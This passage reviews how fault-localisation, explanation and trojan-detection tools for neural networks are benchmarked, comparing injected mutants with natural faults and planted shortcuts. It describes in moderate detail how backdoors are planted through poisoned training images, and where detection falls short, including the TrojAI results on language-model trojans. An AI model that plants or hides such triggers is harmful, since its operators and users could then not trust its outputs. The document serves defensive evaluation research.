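| Individual natural faults named | 25 of 65 (38%) |

The figures for mutants are for the version that covers eight operators. Its accuracy of 94% overstates how well it works, because the correct answer to "does this network have this type of fault?" is usually no. The reported precision and recall imply that a tool that always answered no would be about 80% accurate. Recall is a better basis for comparison, and it falls from 79% on mutants to 38% on natural faults.

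All 65 faults in this count belong to types in Deep4Deep's training set, so its inability to identify other types, such as too few epochs or unscaled data, does not explain the drop. It identified only 4 of the 22 faults in activation functions, although three of its ten operators change activation functions.

The way the researchers divided the mutants into training and test sets is a more likely explanation. The 3,900 mutants came from 30 models, an average of 130 each, and Wardat and colleagues do not mention keeping all the mutants of one model in the same set. If they split the mutants at random, nearly every network in the test set would have close relatives in the training set, some differing by a single setting. Deep4Deep could then do well by recognising how a particular digit classifier behaves when somebody changes its optimiser, which would not help with an unrelated network.

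The same operators also made the training and test mutants, so even with new networks, a high score could mean only that Deep4Deep has learned to recognize DeepCrime's changes. Wardat and colleagues could separate these explanations with two tests, one holding back all the mutants of some models and the other holding back all the mutants from some versions of an operator. In the second, they could train on mild changes to the learning rate and test on severe ones. If recall stayed near 79% in both tests, the drop on natural faults would have to come from something else, such as the way developers combine several mistakes in one script.

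For now, the natural cases are the better guide, and Deep4Deep has no advantage over its competitors on them. Deep4Deep and DeepFD, which both learned from injected faults, each named 25 of the 65 faults, and DeepDiagnosis, which uses handwritten rules, named 26. Deep4Deep performed well at the easier task of telling faulty networks from sound ones, recognising all 44 faulty networks and raising only four false alarms on the repaired versions.

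## How injected faults compare with the faults developers report

Deep4Deep's lower recall on natural faults may come from how its developers split their data, or mutants and natural faults may damage a network in different ways. To compare the two kinds of fault, researchers need both a faulty program that still runs and a corrected version of it, which few reported natural faults have. The makers of defect4ML, a fault collection, could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults they found on GitHub and Stack Overflow, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*.

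In that study, Zaheed Ahmed, Philip Makedonski and Jens Grabowski compared mutants with 86 natural faults from four collections. Jahangirova and colleagues audited five collections, including three of those four, to see whether the faults in them match what developers originally reported.

| Collection | What it contains | Faults compared with mutants | Faults audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Errors in training data, such as duplicates and missing values | 19 | 0 |
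| DeepFD | Faults in Keras training scripts | 25 | 36 |
| DeepLocalize | Faults in Keras training scripts | 18 | 38 |
| defect4ML | Faults in Keras and TensorFlow programs | 24 | 68 |
| SFData | Arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, which usually cause a crash | 0 | 142 |
| TFBugs2018 | Faults in TensorFlow programs | 0 | 21 |

The DeepFD and DeepLocalize collections share their names with the fault localisation tools that their makers tested on them. Ahmed and colleagues left out SFData because its faulty programs don't run, and TFBugs2018 because its programs need very old software. From the other collections, they kept only classifiers whose faulty version ran and came with test data.

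### Two measures of resemblance

For each natural fault, Ahmed and colleagues trained five copies of the faulty network, five of the corrected one and five of each before-training mutant. They made these mutants by applying DeepCrime to the corrected program. For after-training mutants, they applied DeepMutation++ to the corrected networks, once with its default settings and once with a range of settings that alter up to 100% of the weights or neurons.

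They then calculated every test input's killing probability (how often the corrected network gets it right while the altered one gets it wrong), both for the mutant and for the natural fault. Two measures compare these probabilities:

coupling strength = sum of the smaller probability for each input ÷ sum of the mutant's probabilities

overlap = sum of the smaller probability for each input ÷ sum of the larger probability for each input

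Here is an example with three inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Natural fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The coupling strength is 1.2 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.86, and the overlap is 1.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.5. Coupling is high because the inputs that reveal the mutant usually reveal the natural fault too. Overlap is lower because the third input always reveals the natural fault but never the mutant. Coupling matters most for grading tests, since a test set that kills this mutant would probably also catch the natural fault. A mutant meant to behave like the natural fault also needs a high overlap.

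Ahmed and colleagues observe that coupling tends to exceed overlap. This follows from the definitions, because the sum of the larger probabilities is always at least the sum of the mutant's probabilities. Their coupling scores can't be compared with the 73% that Just and colleagues found for ordinary software, because Just and colleagues asked the reverse question of whether tests that expose a natural fault also kill extra mutants.

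### Before-training mutants come closer

The table shows how often DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median score of the three groups.

| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

DeepCrime differs from both versions of DeepMutation++ in coupling and overlap, and all of these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference in coupling is large for DeepMutation++'s default settings and medium for the wider range. The difference in overlap is large for both.

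DeepCrime's mutants are more realistic than DeepMutation++'s, but that doesn't make them good substitutes for natural faults. Most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. If a mutant and a natural fault cause the same number of errors, an overlap of 0.25 means that they share 40% of those errors, so even a typical mutant from the best operator fails mostly on different inputs from the natural fault. DeepMutation++'s best operator had a median coupling of about 0.5, and none of its operators reached an overlap of 0.2.

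All the mutants did worse on CleanML, where overlap stayed below 0.4 and few mutants came close to perfect coupling. DeepCrime can delete, mislabel or add noise to training examples, but it has no operator for missing values or inconsistent entries. CleanML also has no official corrected versions of its datasets, so Ahmed and colleagues tried all the relevant cleaning methods and used the one that gave the best performance. They also had to supply the network, because CleanML was designed for other kinds of classifier. The errors in the data are natural, but nobody had encountered them while building that network.

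The study compares only two tools, so its results may not apply to every tool that injects faults before or after training. It left out MuFF, which makes gentler changes to trained networks, because MuFF has only two operators and had not been peer reviewed. Scores also depended on the type of change. DeepMutation++'s operators for removing, adding or duplicating layers scored worst, while its best operators for weights and neurons scored about as well as the weakest DeepCrime operators.

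Ahmed and colleagues counted ties for the highest median as wins for DeepCrime. At least four of these ties were at zero because the data were too easy to show any difference between most of the networks. Without those four, DeepCrime would still win on coupling for 52 of 82 faults and on overlap for 60. The tie rule doesn't affect the significance tests, which use the medians themselves.

Their reason for the rule is weaker. They argue that ties should go to DeepCrime because it more often produces exceptionally realistic mutants. But DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 and 16 for the two versions of DeepMutation++, so it had many more chances to produce an exceptional one. They use the same argument to play down many of the cases where DeepMutation++ had the higher median.

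### High coupling without much resemblance

A mutant can have high coupling even if it barely changes the network. Suppose clean networks classify an image correctly only half the time. The image's killing probability is then 0.25 even for a mutant with no real fault. If a network with a serious natural fault misclassifies the same image three times out of four, the killing probability for that fault is 0.375. A mutant that differs from the original only on images like this one has a coupling of 1, but its overlap is low if the natural fault also causes many other errors.

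This may have affected one of the best-scoring operators, in which DeepCrime removes the validation set (data that developers set aside to monitor training). Many programs only print the results of this monitoring, so removing the set doesn't affect the network. *TensorMutation* (2026), which also uses DeepCrime, excluded this operator because it left the trained network unchanged in 13 of the 17 programs where it applied. Yet in Ahmed and colleagues' study, the operator had one of the three highest coupling scores, about 0.6, though its overlap was middling.

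DeepCrime is supposed to discard mutants with no detectable effect, so the ones that remained may have come from programs where the validation set mattered. Ahmed and colleagues could check the effect of ambiguous inputs by calculating the coupling of a second group of networks trained from the corrected program without any mutation. If those networks scored nearly as high as the mutants, much of the measured coupling would come from ambiguous inputs.

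A very severe natural fault has a similar effect. If the faulty network gets every input wrong, every input that reveals a mutant also reveals the fault, and all mutants have a coupling of 1. Both problems affect overlap less, and DeepCrime's lead is larger on that measure.

### Are the collected faults natural?

All of these comparisons assume that the faults in the collections are the ones developers had. Jahangirova and colleagues could analyse 305 of the 490 faults they took from five collections. Some of the others had dead links, or came from forum posts with no code or no replies. Seven entries in defect4ML contained no bug, as the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical or differed only in things like variable names.

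They counted a fault as realistic if it met four conditions:

1. The faulty code in the collection matches the code in the original report.
2. The fix matches a fix suggested or made there.
3. The training data are the same as in the report.
4. The training data are realistic.

They ignored differences that don't affect training, such as added print statements. If a forum answer gave several suggestions, they accepted a fix that used only some of them.

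| Collection | Analysed | Code matches | Fix matches | Same data | Realistic data | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 |
| All | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 (15.4%) |

One of the DeepLocalize faults shows how much a collection can differ from its source. A Stack Overflow user had trained a network on a file called "Phenols-toxicity.csv" to predict a number, and it predicted zero whenever the correct value was negative. The accepted answer explained that the last layer used `relu`, which turns all negative numbers into zero. DeepLocalize replaced the toxicity file with a table made by arranging the correct values that the user had posted to illustrate the problem into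 eight columns. The inputs in this table are therefore just other values from the same list, and the table has nothing to do with predicting toxicity.

In other cases, the makers added faults. DeepFD includes a question from someone whose digit classifier was only 10% accurate because they had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%, but DeepFD's fixed version also changes the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) and two activation functions. One of the new functions is a poor choice for a network that has to pick one of ten digits. In several other DeepFD faults, the faulty version has 20% less training data than in the original report and the fix puts the data back, so a tool tested on one of these would have to find a shortage that the collection's makers had created.

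The makers of the collections had to fill in many gaps because 84% of the faults in the audit came from Stack Overflow, where people often post only part of their code and don't say what data they used. Neural network developers tend to upload their code to GitHub only once it works, so their earlier mistakes rarely appear there. Jahangirova and colleagues liken the reconstructed faults to handmade mutants. They also warn of a conflict of interest, since four of the five collections come from people who wanted to test their own tools. The exception, defect4ML, has the highest share of faults that meet all four conditions.

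The 15.4% figure is somewhat harsh. SFData's faults are arrays with the wrong shape, and a program that tries to multiply two incompatible arrays will crash whatever numbers are in them. Without SFData, 46 of the remaining 163 faults (28%) meet all four conditions. The fourth condition also concerns whether a fault matters in practice more than whether it is natural. One forum user, for example, really did get stuck on the trivial task of training a network to tell rows of ones from rows of zeros. If matching code and a matching fix are enough, 127 of the 305 faults (42%) qualify.

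Natural faults can also be easier to repair than injected ones when they come from toy problems. Jahangirova and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which repair tools did better on natural faults from DeepFD than on mutants. They attribute this to the mutants' larger networks and datasets. A gap between injected and natural faults may therefore partly reflect differences between the networks that contain them.

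### Running the faults again

Jahangirova and colleagues next tried to reproduce 90 faults. These were the 46 outside SFData that met all four conditions, plus 44 from SFData that met the two conditions on code. They ran each faulty and fixed version 20 times. For faults that lower performance, they required the fixed version's worst run to at least match the faulty version's best run, and they also ran a statistical test. They reproduced 49 faults, 46 of which behaved consistently in every run.

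SFData accounts for 29 of the 49, and the other 20 came from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), which introduced defect4ML, describes the collection's faults as "fully reproducible", but Jahangirova and colleagues could reproduce only 12 of the 29 they tried. Of the other 17, the fix made no significant difference in nine and made performance worse in two. Four programs stopped with errors, and two needed old versions of TensorFlow that the researchers could not install.

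Some of the nine cases without a significant difference may still be natural mistakes, though they are not faults under the definition that requires poor performance. For example, a developer might have set a poor learning rate, changed it on someone's advice and seen better results through luck.

### Single and combined faults

DeepCrime injects one fault at a time, but 38% of the reported cases in the audit have several faults. The cases average 1.8 faults each, with a maximum of 13. SFData lowers this average because most of its cases have only one fault. DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML together average about 2.5. Some of the extra faults came from the benchmark makers' own changes, as in the digit classifier above, but even the cases that meet all four conditions average 1.7.

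Jahangirova and colleagues also checked whether DeepCrime has a suitable operator for every part of each reported fault, and found that it does for 62 of the 305 (20%). That total includes SFData and TFBugs2018, which DeepCrime was unlikely to cover because it has no operators for array shapes and works only with Keras. Without those two collections, the share rises to 61 of 142 (43%). Both figures count a combined fault as covered if somebody could recreate it by applying DeepCrime several times, which is a generous standard. Neither figure measures whether the resulting network would behave like the original faulty one.

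Combining mutations might make injected faults more like real ones. In ordinary software, some mutants with two or more changes are harder to kill than mutants with only one of those changes, and *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) suggests that certain kinds may represent real faults better. For neural networks, the main obstacle is the number of training runs. DeepCrime's median of 153 mutants per program would give 11,628 pairs, and training each pair five times would take more than 58,000 runs. Jahangirova and colleagues propose using their records to find the most common combinations and injecting only those.

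Single mutants might still be suitable for grading tests if the coupling effect holds for neural networks, but they are a poor basis for grading localisation tools. A tool that stops after finding one fault gets a perfect score on a single mutant, but a developer whose model has three faults may fix the one the tool reports and see no improvement.

Combined faults may affect the comparison in Ahmed and colleagues' results. By their lists, 36 of their 86 faults combine several defects, and 35 of those are in DeepFD and DeepLocalize. DeepCrime had the highest coupling for 23 of the 43 faults in these two collections, compared with 33 of the 43 in CleanML and defect4ML. It had the highest overlap for similar numbers of faults, 33 and 31 respectively. The difference in coupling is possibly because several defects together do more damage, so that almost any input that kills a mutant also reveals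 the fault. This would raise the coupling of all mutants and make the two tools harder to tell apart.

Injected faults can also be in different parts of a program from real ones. In the audit, faulty data preparation was the second most common type, with 69 of 547 individual defects, after wrong activation functions with 76, but DeepCrime can't directly imitate it. *torchtest2* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the PyTorch library. Its 18 automatic checks for bugs that don't crash a program detected far more injected bugs than the older checks they were meant to replace. But in two collections of real bugs of this kind, most were outside the model, where the checks are of little use. A benchmark that injects faults only into the model would not have revealed this limitation.

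### What the audit does to the comparison

Of the 86 natural faults in Ahmed and colleagues' study, 67 come from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. Jahangirova and colleagues analysed 142 faults from these collections, and only 42 met all four conditions. If the faults that Ahmed and colleagues took from each collection are typical of that collection, about 17 of the 67 would meet all four.

The study appears to include some of the faults that failed the audit. One of its DeepFD cases is a digit classifier with wrong preprocessing, two wrong activation functions and a poor batch size. The fix described above changes exactly these things. Another DeepFD case has 20,000 artificial training examples that are very easy to separate. The rows of ones and zeros fit that description, and there are also 20,000 of them.

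Some of the 86 faults also seem to be duplicates. Jahangirova and colleagues note that DeepFD and DeepLocalize share many Stack Overflow posts. In Ahmed and colleagues' lists, 11 of the 18 DeepLocalize faults match the DeepFD fault listed under the same number in both data type and number of layers. A 16-layer network trained on 979 examples appears in three collections, with four faults listed in DeepFD, three in DeepLocalize and one in defect4ML. The only fault on all three lists is a wrong activation function, so a tool that identified only that fault would have a recall of 0.25, 0.33 or 1, depending on the collection.

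Duplicate faults make the results look more significant than they are, because the tests treat all 86 faults as independent. The p-values are very low, though, so duplicates alone probably don't explain DeepCrime's lead over DeepMutation++.

The makers' changes are a more serious concern, because many of them alter the number of epochs, the amount of data, the loss function or an activation function, all of which DeepCrime alters too. Its mutants may therefore resemble these "natural" faults partly because people made both in much the same way. If this were the main reason for DeepCrime's lead, the lead should be largest in the collections with the most altered faults. In the audit, only 17% of the DeepFD faults match their sources in both code and fix, compared with 71% in defect4ML, so the lead should be larger in DeepFD. The evidence is mixed. DeepCrime had the highest coupling for a smaller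 share of the faults in DeepFD (60%) than in defect4ML (75%), but the highest overlap for a slightly larger share (80% compared with 71%). With about 25 faults from each collection, either difference could be due to chance.

So the ranking probably holds for the faults in these collections, but it is much less certain that it holds for the faults developers actually have. For the same reason, the low overlap scores could mean either that the mutants are unrealistic or that the faults they were compared with are. Jahangirova and colleagues have published their assessment of each fault, so researchers could fairly easily repeat the comparison using only the faults that passed. That would leave very few, because only 20 faults from the three shared collections both met all four conditions and could be reproduced, and some of those may not be in classifiers.

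## Testing explanation methods on image models with planted shortcuts and triggers

A correct training script can still produce a network that has learned something its developers did not want, such as a pneumonia classifier that recognises a hospital's stamp. The localisation tools described above would not help, because no setting is wrong. Explanation methods are supposed to show what the network has learned. To test them, researchers plant an unwanted shortcut or trigger and check whether the explanations reveal it.

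A spurious correlation is a misleading link, like the one between the stamp and the disease. A trojan, or backdoor, is a rule that somebody hides in a network to make it give an output of their choosing when a certain trigger appears in the input.

The most common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, a picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much that pixel mattered to the network's answer. The simplest method for making one calculates how much the score for that answer would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Another, called occlusion, covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score falls.

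### Bugs in the data, the weights and the input

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted bugs by where they enter the machine learning process and planted examples of each kind. They tested 15 methods of making saliency maps.

| Where the bug enters | What they planted | Did the maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same background behind every animal of one class | Mostly |
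| Training data | Wrong labels on 10% of the images | No |
| Model | Random weights in place of learned ones | Not with several of the methods |
| Input | Images of a kind the network had not trained on | Not reliably by eye |

For the background bug, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. An ideal explanation map would be bright across the background and dark on the animal. They compared each method's maps with this ideal using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

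They also used a more lenient standard, on which all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. It weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without an animal, so the score partly measures how well a method's maps match each other. VarGrad, one of the two methods that had scored below 0.1, got 0.98.

The test for wrong labels compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network that had learned the right label and one from a network that had learned the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is not very surprising, since a saliency map shows where the evidence is in the image, and the object is in the same place under either label.

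The test of damaged weights used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced almost the same maps after the upper layers were randomized, so these maps could not reveal a fault in those layers.

For the last bug, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs. Many of the maps looked like those from a network trained on clothing. With the simple gradient method, the digit network's maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's maps, but the two networks' rankings of pixels by importance were unrelated. Someone looking at either map would probably see only the outline of a garment.

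Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With the three methods in the study, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps for the background model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps therefore gave only moderate help with the background bug, where people needed them most, and even less with the bugs that people could detect without them.

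### Knowing what to look for

In the background experiment, the researchers knew which feature they had planted and measured whether the maps highlighted it. A developer usually doesn't know which feature to check for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in all the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

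To check that each signal had worked, the researchers added it to images that the network did not already assign to the chosen class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class.

When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes, they could use saliency maps to confirm that a spurious model relied on them. They could also use TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. Neither method worked well for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

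It matters whether the developer knows the signal, because the signal determines which inputs to examine. A saliency map describes the network's response to one image, so it can't highlight a tag in an X-ray that has no tag. The developer has to choose an image with the tag and compute the map for the class associated with the tag. TCAV tests only concepts someone has thought of. A third approach, ranking training images by their influence on a prediction, also needs a test image that contains the signal.

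On images without the tag, three of the four saliency methods produced different maps for a spurious model than for a normal one. The similarity between the maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But the difference did not point to a tag, and a developer with only one model would have no other maps to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task.

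The 2022 study also included a larger test with 200 people. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, again on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
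| SmoothGrad (saliency maps) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the spurious model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. This holds if a rating of 2 counts as rejection. But among people who had TCAV, the warning lowered the ratings of both the spurious and the normal model by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart.

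### Maps that blame a sound model

A test that contains only faulty models cannot detect false alarms. A method that highlighted the hospital tag in every X-ray would get a perfect score, although its maps would be the same for a network that ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also showed tagged images to their normal models. The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

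| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the saliency maps scored nearly as well at highlighting the tag for normal models, which ignored it, as for models that relied on it. With the gradient method, the normal model's maps scored higher. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation would look like the best method in a benchmark without normal models, but it also gave some of the strongest false alarms. TCAV did better, and its results did not suggest that the normal models relied on the tag.

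The false alarms may occur because printed text has sharp edges, and some methods may highlight edges whatever the model has learned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore used a simple edge detector, which uses no information from the network, as a baseline. They planted trojans in two networks, each with a small picture as its trigger, and tested 16 methods on images that contained the trigger. They scored each method by the correlation between its maps and the trigger's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. These conditions favoured the methods, since the trigger was in plain view in every image.

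### Recovering a trigger that nobody has seen

Feature synthesis methods can look for a trigger without an image that contains it. They start from an input such as random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's score for a chosen class. If the network has learned to classify any image containing a fork as a cicada, the image synthesized for "cicada" may look like a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods, two of them their own, on 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images and then training the finished network for two more epochs, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

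| Type of trojan | Trigger | Share of images altered for each trojan | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley face | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of the whole image, such as jaguar fur | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic, because the researchers only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the trigger object. A badly collected dataset might similarly link forks with the wrong class.

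Casper and colleagues scored the methods by showing people ten synthesised images for each trojan and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They ran a separate survey of 100 people for each method, plus one that combined the images from all nine. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The combined images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style trojans.

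The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, but it did worse and was less consistent. A current model that handles both images and text would probably be a better judge, but any automatic judge needs checking against people first.

A 2024 competition later used the trojans as its test and added four secret ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that an entry called FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. FEUD synthesises a trigger, uses another network to describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to make the picture clearer. On the 12 original trojans, people chose correctly 45% of the time on average. The average was 59% for patches and 63% for natural features, but 12.5% for styles, the rate expected from guessing. Results also varied widely within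 each type. People recognised the sandwich 88% of the time and the apple only 3% of the time, which is so far below chance that it suggests the apple pictures misled them.

These tests were easier than a real search in several ways. Participants knew there was a trigger and chose it from eight options. The synthesis methods were also given the class that the trojan produced. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar ImageNet network might have to search all 1,000 classes, and most of the resulting pictures would have nothing to do with a trojan. The survey also included no network without a trojan, so it could not measure how often people would see a trigger where none existed.

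Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise, and they warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs because the network learns a very strong link between trigger and output. Natural shortcuts can also be much less visible. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues mentions a hip-fracture classifier that relied on which scanner had made the X-ray, a cue that could not be shown as a small picture in a multiple-choice question. The blurred backgrounds and the style trojans are probably the closest planted equivalents, and the methods usually missed them.

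### Finding groups of images that a model gets wrong

A developer may care more about where a network fails than about which parts of an image it uses. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a group of images that share a recognisable theme, such as zebras with people, and on which the model does significantly worse. A blindspot discovery method takes the model and a set of labelled images and returns a list of suspected blindspots.

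The researchers wanted to know every blindspot in a model, so they generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present. They planted each blindspot by mislabeling every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

The scoring has two steps:

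1. A suspected group belongs to a true blindspot if at least 80% of its images come from that blindspot.
2. The method has discovered the blindspot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images.

Suppose a blindspot contains 100 images, and a method returns three non-overlapping groups of 50. If the groups contain 45, 42 and 10 images from the blindspot, the first two belong to it and together contain 87 of its images. The method has discovered the blindspot, but one of its three groups is a false discovery.

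Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 networks with one to three blindspots each. They then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Blindspots discovered, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blindspots discovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
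| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs despite the easier thresholds. PlaneSpot, which the researchers designed themselves, came first both times, but Spotlight and Domino swapped places. Domino sorts images using CLIP, whose training images were much more like photographs than coloured shapes. Someone choosing between Spotlight and Domino for real photographs based on the shape results would have picked the wrong one.

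Some general patterns did carry over. The methods found a smaller share of a model's blindspots when there were several, often because they merged two blindspots into one group. Most methods also had more trouble with narrowly defined blindspots, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras.

The photograph results may even be too favourable. The researchers excluded 25 of the 90 networks because they had not learned all the intended blindspots. When the researchers tried to plant several blindspots in one network, it was less likely to learn the narrow ones, so the remaining networks had more broad blindspots, which the methods find more easily.

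False discoveries are also much harder to count when the images are photographs. A network trained on photographs probably has natural blindspots that nobody has listed, so a reported group that matches no planted blindspot might still be a real blindspot. Even in the experiment with shapes, every network had at least one blindspot, so it was not possible to measure how many a method would report for a network with none.

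Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blindspots differ from natural ones. Planted ones are likely more severe, because training on wrong labels makes a network fail on nearly every image in the group, whereas a natural blindspot might only lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, a 2021 proposal for a shared collection of misleading datasets and buggy models, had raised a similar concern that existing evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios.

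### What TrojAI found about detection

The largest test of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. It began with image classifiers and later added other types, including language models. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated January 2026.

In each round, the organisers trained many models, some with trojans and some without. Teams received a sample of models labelled as trojaned or clean, then submitted programs that estimated how likely each hidden model was to contain a trojan. The main score eventually became ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Unlike the people in Casper and colleagues' survey, the teams had to detect whether a model contained a trojan at all.

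The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion, much like feature synthesis, works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that produces it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, at least in the two rounds the organisers analysed.

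In the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean test models (about 7%) caused false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. The wrongly flagged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered inputs. In one round, half of them had been trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews.

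When trojans are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of all models have trojans, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a trojan, fewer than 2% are correct, even though the detector's ROC-AUC is the same.

Some of these false alarms may be correct detections of natural faults. A "clean" model is one in which nobody planted a trojan, but it may have learned a shortcut by itself, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger, yet the benchmark counts detecting it as an error. The analysis of the 126 models did not establish how many had such a weakness. The report's lessons learned state that TrojAI overcame this problem, but the report also lists telling trojans from natural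 weaknesses as a subject for future research, which seems closer to the evidence.

The strength of the planted trojans also affected some results. A 2024 round on language models included only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the trojaned models from the clean ones perfectly. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

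Detectors also tended to overfit to details specific to one round, such as the learning rate or number of epochs, and moving from images to text took substantial work. By the end of the programme, several teams could detect known types of trojan in models similar to those they had practised on. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem. They also think traditional detection methods cannot handle large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents.

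## Testing auditing tools on language models with planted behaviours

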